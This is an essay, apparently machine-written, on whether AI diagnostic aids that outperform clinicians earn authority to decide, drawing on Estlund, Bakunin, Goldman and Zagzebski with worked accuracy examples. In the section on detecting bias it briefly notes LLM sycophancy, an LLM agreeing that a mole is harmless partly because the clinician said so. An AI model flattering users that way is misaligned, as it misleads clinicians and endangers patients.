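# Expertise, deference and authority: does an AI decision aid that knows more in one domain earn the right to decide?

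## From better knowledge to authority: the argument and its terms

A decision aid is a system that gives a prediction, diagnosis or recommendation to someone who has to make a decision. Some newer aids built with artificial intelligence (AI) are more accurate than the professionals they advise, at least on the bounded set of questions, or domain, on which researchers have tested them. A party has an epistemic advantage over another in a domain if it is more likely to reach true or accurate beliefs there. The debate over decision aids is about whether such an advantage justifies believing the system, acting on its recommendations, or handing it the decision.

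Suppose a clinician examines a mole on a patient's forearm and thinks it is harmless. Her clinic has a diagnostic system that classifies photographs of skin lesions, and over many past cases it has been right more often than she has. It classifies this mole as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. She looks again and still thinks the mole is harmless. Someone now has to decide whether to biopsy it.

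### What the clinician could do with the output

She could treat it as advice, meaning an opinion or recommendation that the receiver is free to weigh and reject. She would then consider it alongside the patient's history, the feel of the lesion and her memory of similar cases, and make up her mind. Or she could defer, which means adopting a source's view because it is that source's view. If the software highlights an uneven border that she had missed, and she changes her mind after seeing it for herself, she is responding to the evidence rather than deferring. She defers only if she comes to believe "melanoma" because that was the system's output.

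When a clinician delegates a decision, another party makes it, and that party's choice takes effect without her judgment. A clinic might, for example, send photographs straight to the system and book a biopsy for every patient it flags. Researchers who study AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, use the word more broadly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, also include the assignment of responsibility, which brings in accountability for the outcome. But the clinician can delegate a task without delegating a decision. When she sends a sample to the laboratory, she still decides what to do about the result. Delegation also doesn't require an epistemic advantage. An understaffed clinic might delegate to a system no better than its staff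 just to shorten the queue.

An epistemic authority is a source whose word gives someone strong reason to believe something. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, borrows the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, under which A is an epistemic authority for a person in a domain if A is in a substantially better position in that domain, A is able and prepared to help the person reach their knowledge goals, and the person correctly believes this. Authority is therefore relative to the person. The diagnostic system could be an epistemic authority for a newly qualified doctor but not for a senior dermatologist.

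Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be an epistemic authority. Some hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, while others require only that it be in a better epistemic position. In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) argue on different grounds that medical AI is not an epistemic authority, because medicine looks for causes and machine learning finds correlations. That may be a good reason to keep the system from reshaping what counts as medical knowledge. The objection seems weaker in the case of the mole, where a reliable enough correlation can still give the clinician strong reason to expect cancer.

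A practical authority is a party whose directives give others a reason to act or a duty to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) contrasts a doctor's diagnosis, which gives a reason to believe, with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which creates a duty. That duty depends on who issued the limit and how, so it applies even to a driver with excellent grounds for thinking 60 is safe on that stretch. In the clinic, the practical authority is probably the medical director. If the director orders a biopsy for every lesion the system flags, the clinician has a reason to do one whatever she thinks of the mole, even if the director knows nothing about skin.

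### The argument in four steps

It is easy to slide from one of these relations to the next without noticing. Set out in steps, the slide looks like this:

1. The system is more accurate than we are in domain D.
2. So we should believe its outputs about D.
3. So we should do what it recommends when a decision turns on D.
4. So it should have the authority to decide.

Each step in the argument needs an extra premise. The step from accuracy to belief requires that the tested advantage holds in the case at hand and that one has no defeater, meaning information that cancels or weakens the reason to rely on the source. The step from belief to action requires that nothing outside D bears on the decision. The step from action to authority requires that being the better guide confers a right to decide, or that someone who holds that right has passed it on.

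A system's greater accuracy is a stronger reason to believe it than it may seem. Suppose the system is right about 90 moles in 100 and the clinician about 80, and each mole must be classed as "harmless" or "malignant", so exactly one of the two judgments is right whenever they disagree. The ten-mole gap must then come entirely from their disagreements. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 26 moles in 100, and the system will be right about 18 of those, or roughly 69 percent. A clinician who knows only these figures will do worse by always siding with herself than by always siding with the system. Still, 69 percent is well below 90, and it is an average over all kinds of disagreement.

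The clinician usually has information that average accuracy figures leave out. Lange lists four situations in which a person should withhold or reconsider deference: the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or machine source disagrees, or the person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. For example, she may remember that the patient burned his arm on that spot last month, which no photograph records. The "we" in the opening premise also needs care, because a model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this doctor, as Berz (2026) points out in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. Without any such complication, Lange thinks she should defer. Whether deferring means dropping her own reasons or adding the output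 to them is a separate dispute.

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, give the best case in medicine for moving from belief to action. They argue that a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the opinion of a specialist in reading them. If a system outperforms the specialist in every respect in which the specialist outperforms the general practitioner, the system takes over the specialist's role, and practitioners have a prima facie obligation (one that holds unless something overrides it) to align their verdicts with its outputs. Bjerring and Busch allow that practical know-how that can't be encoded in software, or a patient's right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis, might override this obligation.

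Some writing on AI advice barely separates verdicts from decisions. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting melanoma, observes that once clinicians think of AI as an "expert guide", ignoring its output becomes hard to justify. But a clinician could accept the system's verdict of melanoma and still leave the mole alone, because the patient is 94 and has told her that he wants no more surgery. She could also think the mole harmless and take a sample anyway, because a small wound is worth accepting to rule out even a modest chance of cancer. In that case, her disagreement with the system makes no difference to what she does.

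Now suppose that she would do best to follow the system's recommendation every time. Concluding that the system should therefore decide is what the political philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in *Democratic Authority* (2007). He gives the example of medicine, where patients have good reason to defer to an expert, but the doctor's right to make decisions and perform procedures on them comes mainly from their consent.

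In Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund considers a replacement premise, that whoever actually knows best what should be done may make laws accordingly and enforce them. We could then settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether they were correct, which he finds absurd. He still thinks bosses can be legitimate. In the follow-up, Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he insists that his question about what makes someone a boss is not rhetorical and sometimes has a satisfactory answer.

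His target is the state, which most people never agreed to obey. The missing premise is easier to find in a clinic, because a patient can consent and a hospital can adopt a policy. But then the right to decide comes from the patient or the hospital, and the system's accuracy is only a reason they might have for granting it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority addresses whether better judgment can, by itself, do more than provide such a reason.

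### Bakunin's bootmaker

The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin drew the line in nearly the same place. He wrote the passage in early 1871, and it was published in 1882, after his death. After attacking the authority of church and state in *God and the State*, he denies that he rejects all authority: "In the matter of boots, I refer to the authority of the bootmaker". For houses, canals and railways he goes to the architect or the engineer, but he lets none of them impose their authority on him and reserves the right to criticise and censure. (Shawn Wilbur's newer translation of the passage, in Bakunin's *What is Authority*, has "criticism and verification", which fits a diagnostic system rather better.) He also consults several specialists, compares their opinions and picks the one that seems soundest to him.

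He goes further along the four steps than one might expect of an anarchist. He is ready to follow the specialists' "indications and even their directions" to a certain extent and for as long as he finds it necessary, but he won't grant them a standing that he cannot withdraw. He admits that he needs specialists, since no one can master more than a little of human knowledge, yet he regards none of them as infallible. He thinks that absolute faith in any of them would make him an instrument of someone else's will and interests, and would even damage the success of his own undertakings.

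Just before the bootmaker passage, Bakunin considers a harder case: an academy of the most illustrious scientists, moved only by love of truth, who write laws in perfect harmony with the latest science. He calls this a monstrosity, partly because science is always incomplete. That objection loses some force as the adviser improves. He also objects that people who obeyed such laws out of reverence, without understanding them, would be a society of brutes. Greater accuracy does not answer this objection, and it is stronger when nobody can follow how a system works. He adds that academicians with sovereign power would soon care mostly about keeping it. This claim is about human beings, so with a diagnostic system it would have to apply to the company that sells it or the managers who install it.

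A weakness in Bakunin's position is that choosing the opinion that seems soundest assumes a layman can tell which one is. Someone who consults several bootmakers can at least test their advice by wearing the boots. A clinician may learn from a laboratory report who was right about a mole, but only if somebody took a sample.

### Why the question has become practical

Whether better knowledge confers authority became a practical question for clinicians once machines began to outperform them on some tested tasks. In one comparison that Berz cites, groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85 percent of doctors on realistic written cases. Lawyers now debate whether a doctor who declines to defer to a statistically superior machine is negligent. Berz argues that under English law, accuracy alone creates no duty to use or follow the machine. The system also needs regulatory approval, endorsement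 from a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in the UK, and enough transparency for a doctor to judge when to rely on it. Once it has all of these, a doctor who doesn't use it should have to explain why, and unease alone is not a sufficient reason. On this view, the doctor is under real pressure to act on the outputs and remains legally accountable for the decision.

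Doctors have no settled routine for handling a disagreement with an algorithm. They are trained to resolve differences with equally experienced colleagues by explaining their reasoning to each other and looking for the error. But according to the systematic review *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, it is unclear how much weight an algorithm's suggestion carries when a physician disagrees with it.

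*German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* reports a survey that asked 833 students what should happen when a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagree about a treatment decision. Of these, 82.5 percent agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail, and 8.4 percent agreed that the algorithm's should. On a separate item, 30.5 percent agreed that the patient should choose. Because the question was about treatment, a student could consistently trust the algorithm's diagnosis and still want a human to decide.

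Outside medicine, people also seem to distinguish between consulting a machine and letting it act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people in the US and the UK three AI advisers, each of which matched the participant's values in its recommendations, its reasons or both. The dilemmas were everyday ones, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Participants then considered new tasks and chose which adviser, if any, they would use. They chose none in 12 percent of cases when the task was to consult an adviser, and in 38 percent when it was to let one act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical and had no correct answers, so the study did not test how people respond to superior accuracy. The results do suggest that an adviser can match someone's values and still not get permission to act.

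That reluctance has limits. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that people already grant generative AI epistemic authority for jobs like summarising patient consultations and assessing job applications. Kerasidou and Kerasidou report that NICE has approved a skin-cancer detection system that clinics can also use autonomously. In a clinic that used it that way, the disagreement about the mole might never come up, because no clinician would have to look at it.

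## What it means to know more in one domain, and how others can tell

The argument that an AI system's accuracy gives it authority assumes that the system is more accurate than we are in some domain. A clinic that lets software sort moles without a clinician present has already accepted this assumption. But the assumption doesn't specify whom the system outperforms, at which task, or on what evidence, and the people who most need to know are usually the least able to check the system's work.

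### Being ahead and being an expert

An epistemic advantage is relative to a person, a domain, a time and a goal. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, builds all four into his account of authority. The domain matters because a virologist who knows far more than we do about viruses may know no more than we do about plumbing. The time matters because competence can lapse. Jäger borrows the example of a doctor who used to give sane advice but one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. Time matters even more with software, because a vendor can replace the model overnight and keep the product's name. The goal may be true belief, knowledge or understanding. A system that names the right disease more often than a medical school tutor may still be worse than the tutor at helping a student understand the disease.

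Jäger also requires a substantial gap. If one person is right 80 percent of the time and another 78 percent, we would not normally call the first an authority for the second, though someone with nothing else to go on would do slightly better by following the first. How big the gap should be depends on the domain and the stakes. A very large gap is also a problem, because the novice then can't follow the specialist's vocabulary or background knowledge.

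Expertise is different from authority. Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that an expert needs a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to use them on new questions. Goldman admits that the threshold for "substantial" is vague, but knowing more than most people is not enough. If nearly everyone has many false beliefs about a subject, someone who avoids a few of them is still not an expert. So a person can be an authority without being an expert, like the grandmother in one of Jäger's examples who can tell a child how fish breathe but is not an expert on fish. An expert who cannot or will not help a layperson is also not an authority for that layperson, at least on the definition that Lange takes from Jäger.

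We should prefer the more accurate of two sources, but we should believe it only if its accuracy also passes some threshold. Suppose a system names the right disease in 40 of every 100 baffling cases, and doctors manage 30. The system's diagnosis is more likely to be right than a doctor's, but it is still probably wrong. A doctor should therefore treat it as the best available guess and order the next test accordingly.

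### Where an advantage comes from

One source can know more than another because it has more evidence. Jäger calls the simplest case a "purely positional advantage", as when a friend phones from another part of the world and tells you that the sun is shining there. She isn't cleverer than you, and you would know as much if you were standing next to her. A decision aid usually has a lot of evidence of one kind and little of another. A skin-lesion classifier may have learned from more photographs than a clinician will see in her career, but it has only one photograph of this patient, whom the clinician can examine in person.

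A source can also reason better from the same evidence. Goldman's definition of an expert includes this skill. Faced with a new question, an expert draws on the right part of what she knows and performs the right operations on it. Two people with the same training can look at the same mole and give different weight to an uneven border.

A source may also be more accurate only because its judgments are less noisy. Noise is variation in judgments that the case does not explain, such as when a clinician reads the same photograph differently in the morning and at the end of a long shift. Imagine a clinician whose considered reading is right about 90 moles in 100, but who gives the opposite answer one time in ten because she is tired or distracted. She will be right about 82 in 100: 81 where she gave her correct reading, plus one where a slip happened to correct a mistake. Software that always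 gave her considered reading would be right about 90, eight more than she is, even though it has no knowledge that she lacks.

These three sources of advantage call for different responses. If the system is only more consistent, she could close much of the gap by looking twice on different days. If it reasons better from the photograph, looking again will not help her much, though what she knows from outside the photograph still counts. She would have nothing to add only if the system had all her evidence and more, which is hard to establish when the patient is sitting in front of her. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between the three.

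### Whether a machine can be an expert

Many philosophers think that a machine cannot be an epistemic authority, however accurate it is. They usually argue that an authority must know or understand much more than a novice, that knowing and understanding require beliefs, and that a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, has no beliefs. According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), the philosopher Rico Hauswald (2025) identifies three possible responses: deny that LLMs are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of authority. Hauswald changes the definition. On his account, deferring to an LLM means treating its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to adopt the view they suggest, and this is warranted if the outputs are reliably related to the truth. According to Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical,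 and Yet He Plays* (2026), Hauswald reached this account partly by noticing that people already defer to sources that have no beliefs.

*Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes a definition of a human expert as someone who can help laypeople cognitively. A good diagnostic system might meet that condition more easily than a brilliant specialist who communicates poorly.

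One of Mizrahi's two objections to Hauswald is that LLMs are "bullshit machines", a philosophical term for machines that produce talk without concern for whether it is true, and that such machines do not deserve our epistemic respect. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*, and the question is a good one. A thermometer can be reliable even though it has no concern for the truth. Indifference to truth is a reason to doubt a person's word because, in people, it usually goes with being wrong. When we have counted how often a source is right, we don't need to guess from its attitude.

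Mizrahi's other objection is that LLMs cannot take responsibility for their outputs. Sparrow et al. (2025) go further in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems right about action in a hospital, where a patient harmed by a missed melanoma needs someone to answer for it, but it is less convincing about belief. If a well-tested system classes a mole as malignant, the clinician has a reason to worry about the mole even if the manufacturer has gone bankrupt and no one else is accountable for the system.

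*Experts or Authorities* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) argues that expertise requires intellectual abilities and a relation to understanding that AI systems lack. But when a person successfully makes such a system her own, the paper argues, the two form a hybrid that can be both an expert and an authority. A summary by the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine adds that the AI can hold only "weak authority" in certain contexts. The proposal fits a dermatologist who knows how her software tends to behave fairly well. It fits less well with a clinic that uses the software on its own, which would have no hybrid and so no expert, even if it missed fewer cancers than before. The proposal also assumes that the person and system together perform better than either alone, which would have to be measured.

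Another dispute is whether AI systems are instruments or experts. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, Opacity, and Trust in AI Systems*, criticizes a common analogy, which holds that users cannot follow an AI system's reasoning any more than laypeople can follow an expert's, so the same blind trust suits both. Boisseau denies that this shared opacity makes the two alike. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Bell would leave the definitions alone, because redefining "authority" does little to help people decide when to rely on a system. He proposes reasoning about AI systems as if they were human witnesses, while keeping track of where the comparison fails.

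Bell seems right that calling a classifier an expert or an instrument does little to settle whether to believe it. If everyone agrees that it correctly classifies 90 in 100 moles of the kind the clinician is examining, neither label changes that number. The dispute matters more for kinds of cases that nobody has tested. We expect someone who understands skin cancer to notice when a case is strange and to say so, which lets us trust a dermatologist somewhat beyond her record. If a system has no understanding, or we can't tell whether it has any, we have only its record, and we should be slower to rely on it outside the tested cases.

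### What a measured advantage measures

Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, is a good example of how researchers establish an advantage. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming a diagnosis. Microsoft described the set-up in a 2025 preprint on an earlier version. The doctor or the system starts from a short summary, and a separate language model with the full case file releases a finding only when asked. This is closer to a doctor's work than an exam question that supplies all the relevant facts, because the test includes deciding what to find out.

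On 304 very hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, while physicians who could use reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. The journal may print such cases because they are baffling, and few patients may resemble them. The researchers also used 325 more typical emergency cases, on which the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent. The gap shrank from 47 points to 33, which is still very large.

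These figures depend heavily on the comparison group. In the 2025 version, physicians who were not allowed to look anything up scored about 20 percent on the journal cases. Letting doctors consult their books probably explains part of the rise to 36 percent, though the doctors and the cases may have changed too. Generalists also wouldn't normally finish such a case. A family doctor who cannot explain a patient's fevers refers her to a specialist, and may then discuss her with several colleagues. The study shows an advantage over a generalist working from references, which is what a clinic needs to know if that generalist would otherwise decide. It doesn't compare the system with the specialist or a hospital team.

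The simulation also left out parts of clinical practice. A case file has no patient who forgets to mention a drug or plays down their drinking, and nobody has to press on an abdomen and judge whether the wince is real. The score reflects only whether the final diagnosis was correct, not how the patient fared or what happens when a physician sees the system's answer and must decide whether to accept it. None of this gives a reason to think that the physicians would do better than the system in a real ward. The same complications would make diagnosis harder for them too, and the system's lead is large enough that the complications would have to affect the system far more to close it.

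The averages also don't show which cases each side got wrong. The system was wrong on about 17 of every 100 hard cases, and the two percentages are consistent with the physicians being right on all of the cases it got wrong or on none of them.

### An average can hide a gap

Suppose that 80 of every 100 moles a clinic sees are of common kinds and 20 are of rare kinds. The system is right about 95 percent of the common ones and 60 percent of the rare ones. The clinician is right about 80 percent of each.

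| Who decides | Common moles | Rare moles | All moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| The clinician | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The system on common moles, the clinician on rare ones | 95% | 80% | 92% |

A test that reported only the last column would correctly show the system ahead by eight points. Following the system everywhere gives 88 percent, but following it on the common moles and the clinician on the rare ones gives 92, because the clinician is ahead by 20 points on rare moles. The system is therefore better across all the moles this clinic sees, but not in the smaller domain of rare moles.

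To gain the extra four points, the clinician has to know which moles are rare. Let *r* be the share of rare moles that she keeps for herself, and *f* the share of common moles that she keeps. Overall accuracy, in percent, is then 88 + 4*r* − 12*f*, assuming that she and the AI are each as accurate on the moles she keeps as on others of the same kind. Keeping every rare mole gains 20 points on a fifth of the cases, or 4 points overall, and keeping every common one loses 15 points on four fifths of the cases, or 12 points overall. So her sorting helps only if the share of rare moles she keeps is more than three times the share of common ones.

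That is a demanding standard. If she keeps 60 percent of the rare moles and 25 percent of the common ones, accuracy falls to 87.4 percent, slightly lower than if she had always followed the system. She would be right about the system's weakness and still do harm by acting on it. A clinic does better if someone has tested the system separately on each kind of mole and there is a reliable way to tell the kinds apart.

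The same problem arises with human specialists. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) argues that expertise covers a whole field, but whether an expert has authority on a particular question depends on how well founded her belief about that question is. A layperson who has correctly identified an expert therefore still has to assess her authority on the question at hand. With a decision aid, a tester can do some of this in advance by reporting results for narrower groups of cases, until the groups become too small for the percentages to mean much.

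### How an outsider can tell

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman takes up the modern version, in which a novice faces two supposed experts who disagree and has no opinions about the subject that she trusts enough to settle the matter. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that relying on an expert is always blind. Goldman thinks this goes too far, because the novice may lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have good reasons to think the expert has them. This matters even more with an opaque machine, where the clinician may never learn why the system flagged the mole. Bell reports that Hauswald calls the new version, choosing between two machines, the "subject/2-AI" problem.

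Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments by people qualified to judge expertise, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

Arguments are hard for a novice to use directly, because most of their premises are esoteric, meaning she cannot tell whether they are true. Goldman thinks she can sometimes use them indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is some sign that the first knows more. He also allows, much more cautiously, that quick, smooth answers may be a sign of mastery, but warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. LLMs have made this sign nearly worthless, because they answer quickly and smoothly on almost any subject, whether or not they are right. An image classifier, by contrast, may give no argument at all.

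Agreement counts only if the sources are at least partly independent, and Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a degree of belief. Let H be the hypothesis that a mole is malignant, and say that X is an adviser who calls 80 percent of malignant moles malignant, and 20 percent of harmless ones. X's verdict of "malignant" is then four times as likely if H is true as if it is false. A clinician who began at even odds should move to 80 percent. Now a second adviser, Y, agrees. What matters is this ratio:

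P(Y says H, given that X says H and H is true) ÷ P(Y says H, given that X says H and H is false)

If Y is as good as X and works independently, the ratio is again four, the combined evidence favours H by sixteen to one, and she should be about 94 percent confident. If Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and she should stay at 80 percent. An adviser who agrees with X only 40 percent of the time also adds nothing if it is as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right.

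Goldman illustrates this with a guru and his slavish followers. Software supplies purer cases, because five products built on the same underlying model may amount to one adviser. Products from different companies may also have learned from much the same photographs. Their agreement is useful to the extent that one would have been right where the other was wrong, and a buyer will rarely know how often that happens. A dermatologist who examines the patient without seeing the software's output probably gives a more useful second opinion than another classifier would, even if she is less accurate, because she is less likely to make the same mistakes.

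Credentials can also help people judge a decision aid's expertise, though they take a different form. Goldman treats a medical degree as a report from established experts that someone has mastered their methods and basic facts. Regulators' approvals and published test results play the same part for a decision aid. But an exam tests only a sample of what a person can do, and it works because examiners expect anyone who passes to have a much broader competence. A student who can interpret a difficult scan, for example, can also tell that a scan is upside down. Nobody should assume the same of a machine just because it passed a test. Goldman also says novices can infer that people trained by proven experts are probably experts themselves. That inference is weaker for software, because a good fourth version of a product does not guarantee a good fifth.

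Evidence of an expert's interests is often the easiest for an outsider to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. For the same reason, a hospital buying a diagnostic system should ask who paid for the evaluation. LLMs add a bias with no close parallel on Goldman's list. Bell notes that they are prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. If a clinician types that she thinks a mole is harmless, an LLM may agree partly because she said so.

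Goldman thinks track records are a novice's best hope of identifying an expert. A novice who cannot judge an answer when it is given can sometimes check it later, because a question that is esoteric now may become easy to answer. In 2001 an ordinary person could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anybody standing in Santa Fe on that day will know. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must have some way of knowing that the rest of us lack, and we can recognise this without acquiring it ourselves. Novices can check repairs in the same way, since a person who has no idea why the air conditioning failed can feel that it is running again.

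A past record is the kind of evidence that machines supply best. Goldman says that a juror cannot collect the past records of expert witnesses. But a hospital can run a diagnostic system on 10,000 old cases whose outcomes it knows, and run the same version again next month. It can also reword a case and see whether the system's answer changes, which requires no medical knowledge.

A system's track record depends on knowing what happened afterwards. If a clinic biopsies only the moles that the system flags, it learns how many alarms were false but not how many melanomas the system missed, except when a patient comes back ill, and by then the software may have been updated. The clinic can fix this by also biopsying some unflagged moles, but that means cutting into people whom the system has classed as healthy. Storm forecasters don't have this problem, because anyone can see whether a storm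 arrives, whatever the forecast was. Outsiders therefore have much firmer grounds for trusting a machine about the weather than about a mole, even when the accuracy is the same.

Goldman's conclusion is mixed, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic, and doubts that novices who try to choose between conflicting experts can reliably reach a better justified judgment. That worry applies more to a patient comparing two chatbots alone than to a hospital that employs statisticians, and in practice most patients will rely on the hospital's choice. Whether people must be able to know that an authority over them is a good one is a separate question about the right to decide.

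### Epistemic trespassing

A well-earned reputation in one field can mislead people about its owner's judgment in another. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls people "epistemic trespassers" when they have the competence to judge well in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack it. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his peace activism. Ballantyne and Dunning recount in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* that Pauling also championed health benefits of vitamin C that medical experts denied. People had excellent evidence that Pauling was brilliant, but that evidence was about chemistry.

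Some trespassing is hard to avoid because some questions, which Ballantyne calls hybridised questions, belong to several fields. *On "Epistemic Trespassing" and Intellectual Modesty* gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable energy, which requires infrastructure engineering and climatology, among other things. An engineer who answers alone is better placed than a layperson but is still trespassing. One remedy is for people from the different fields to work together. In *Mind the Guardrails*, Levy and Varley defend a good deal of trespassing by people with relevant skills and evidence, provided they also know how and to whom to defer.

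With decision aids, the user is usually the one who mistakes competence at one task for competence at another. Bell describes a scientist who asks one LLM to summarise a literature he doesn't know, suggest improvements to his paper and chat about the work as a lab mate would. He can check the suggestions against his own knowledge, and if they are good he may come to trust the summary, which he can't check. Good advice about his paper is some evidence that the system is generally capable but only weak evidence that the summary is accurate, and he can't tell from the tone of the answers where the system becomes less reliable.

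Human experts can at least warn listeners when they are speaking outside their field. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes a guideline that experts should qualify what they say outside their field when listeners may well take them to be speaking as experts. Satta (2022) applies this guideline to the courtroom in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*. A decision aid gives such a warning only if its designers have built it to do so. A classifier with two possible outputs, "harmless" and "malignant", will give one of them for a photograph of a rash, an insect bite or a coffee stain. A clinician will see that the coffee stain is outside the classifier's domain, but she most needs a warning about a rare lesion that looks like a common one, because she may not notice that it is outside the domain too.

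## Should an expert's view replace your own reasons or be added to them?

Suppose the photograph of a mole is clear, the system has classified moles of this kind well in tests, and nobody has reported a fault. The clinician thinks the mole is harmless because its colour is even and its border looks regular to her. But the system classifies it as malignant, and the system is right more often than she is. Philosophers disagree about what she should do with her own reasons. Preemptionists hold that the better source's view replaces them. On the total evidence view, she should treat it as strong evidence and combine it with everything else she knows. Most of this debate has been about human experts.

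### Zagzebski's thesis

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski stated the preemption thesis in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She writes that an authority's belief that p gives me a reason to believe p which "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p" and "is not simply added to them". She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz. McMyler (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* that, in Raz's theory, an order or a law gives people a reason for action that replaces their own reasons.

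Someone who lets an expert's view replace her own reasons still knows those reasons but doesn't weigh them. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it, without weighing her hurry against the cost of a ticket, though she still knows she is late. Similarly, the clinician would still see the regular border but would not count it for or against malignancy.

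Zagzebski adds that I should treat someone as an authority only if I judge, using my faculties as well as I can, that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself.

How we ordinarily criticize people gives the thesis some support. If someone says "Trust me" and we do, he can't then complain that we failed to check all the evidence. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, compares this to trusting a babysitter, which involves seeing her trustworthiness as a reason not to put cameras around the house. He thinks trusting an expert likewise involves having a reason not to double-check.

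### The track-record argument

The best-known argument for preemption also comes from Raz, who imagined someone taking a financial expert's advice on whether to sell some shares. Applied to belief, it goes like this:

1. Over some range of questions, the authority is right more often than I am.
2. If I always adopt its judgment on those questions, I will be right as often as it is.
3. If I weigh its judgment against my own reasons, I will sometimes end up contradicting it.
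4. In the cases where I contradict it, I will be wrong more often than it is.
5. So weighing leaves me less accurate than the authority, and only replacing my reasons brings me up to its level.

Suppose you and an adviser answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. She gets 90 right, you get 70 right, and your mistakes are independent of hers. On average, you will both be right on 63 questions, she alone on 27, you alone on 7, and neither of you on 3. If you always follow her, you get 90 right. If you keep your own answer in a randomly chosen half of the 34 disagreements, you get 80 right on average.

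Zagzebski also cites experiments on people and rats. When a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red the rest, people tend to predict green on about 75 percent of the trials, which makes them right about 62.5 percent of the time. The rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time.

Premise 4 is the weak one. It holds if you contradict the adviser at random, but Lackey points out that you don't have to. You could follow the adviser except when you are certain that she is wrong or when her claim is highly doubtful. If you could identify even two or three of the seven questions that only you get right, and overruled her on no others, you would beat her record.

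Bokros, a philosopher who has modelled deference in terms of accuracy, replies that someone who could reliably spot an authority's mistakes would be the better judge of those claims, so the authority would not have been an authority on them. This is a fair point about how hard it is to spot such mistakes. In the example, you are right in only 7 of the 34 disagreements, about one in five, and overruling the adviser helps only if you are right in more than half of the cases where you do it.

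Lackey's other reply is a stronger objection to the track-record argument. You could keep counting all your own reasons but give the authority's view so much weight that it always wins. Your record would then be just as good as if you had replaced your reasons with that view. So the argument can show whose verdict to adopt, but not that you should stop counting your own evidence.

### Trust that cannot correct itself

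Lackey's main worry about preemption is that it leaves people unable to notice when they have trusted the wrong person. She imagines a churchgoer who conscientiously judges her pastor to be an authority on morality. He tells her that women are morally inferior to men. On Zagzebski's thesis, his word replaces everything she knows on the subject, and later evidence can't count against it either. If she eventually rejects him, she may have little else to go on, because for years she had no reason to collect evidence of her own.

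Zagzebski replies that we can withdraw someone's authority. In her version of the pills example, your doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. You are more certain that this is a bad idea than that the doctor is a good guide to your health, so you stop treating him as an authority. Lackey answers that in doing so you are weighing his advice against what you already know.

Grundmann defends preemption in *Preemptive Authority* but agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails. Suppose some widgets look red to you, and a trustworthy colleague tells you that red lamps are shining on them. Looking harder won't help you decide whether your colleague is wrong, because the widgets would look red either way. Similarly, Grundmann argues, a patient can't prove a doctor wrong with medical opinions that the doctor's word has displaced. She can use reasons from outside medicine, such as that other doctors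 disagree, that the advice contradicts itself, or that it conflicts with what another discipline has established. She can also work out, without any pharmacology, that 4,000 pills an hour is more than one a second.

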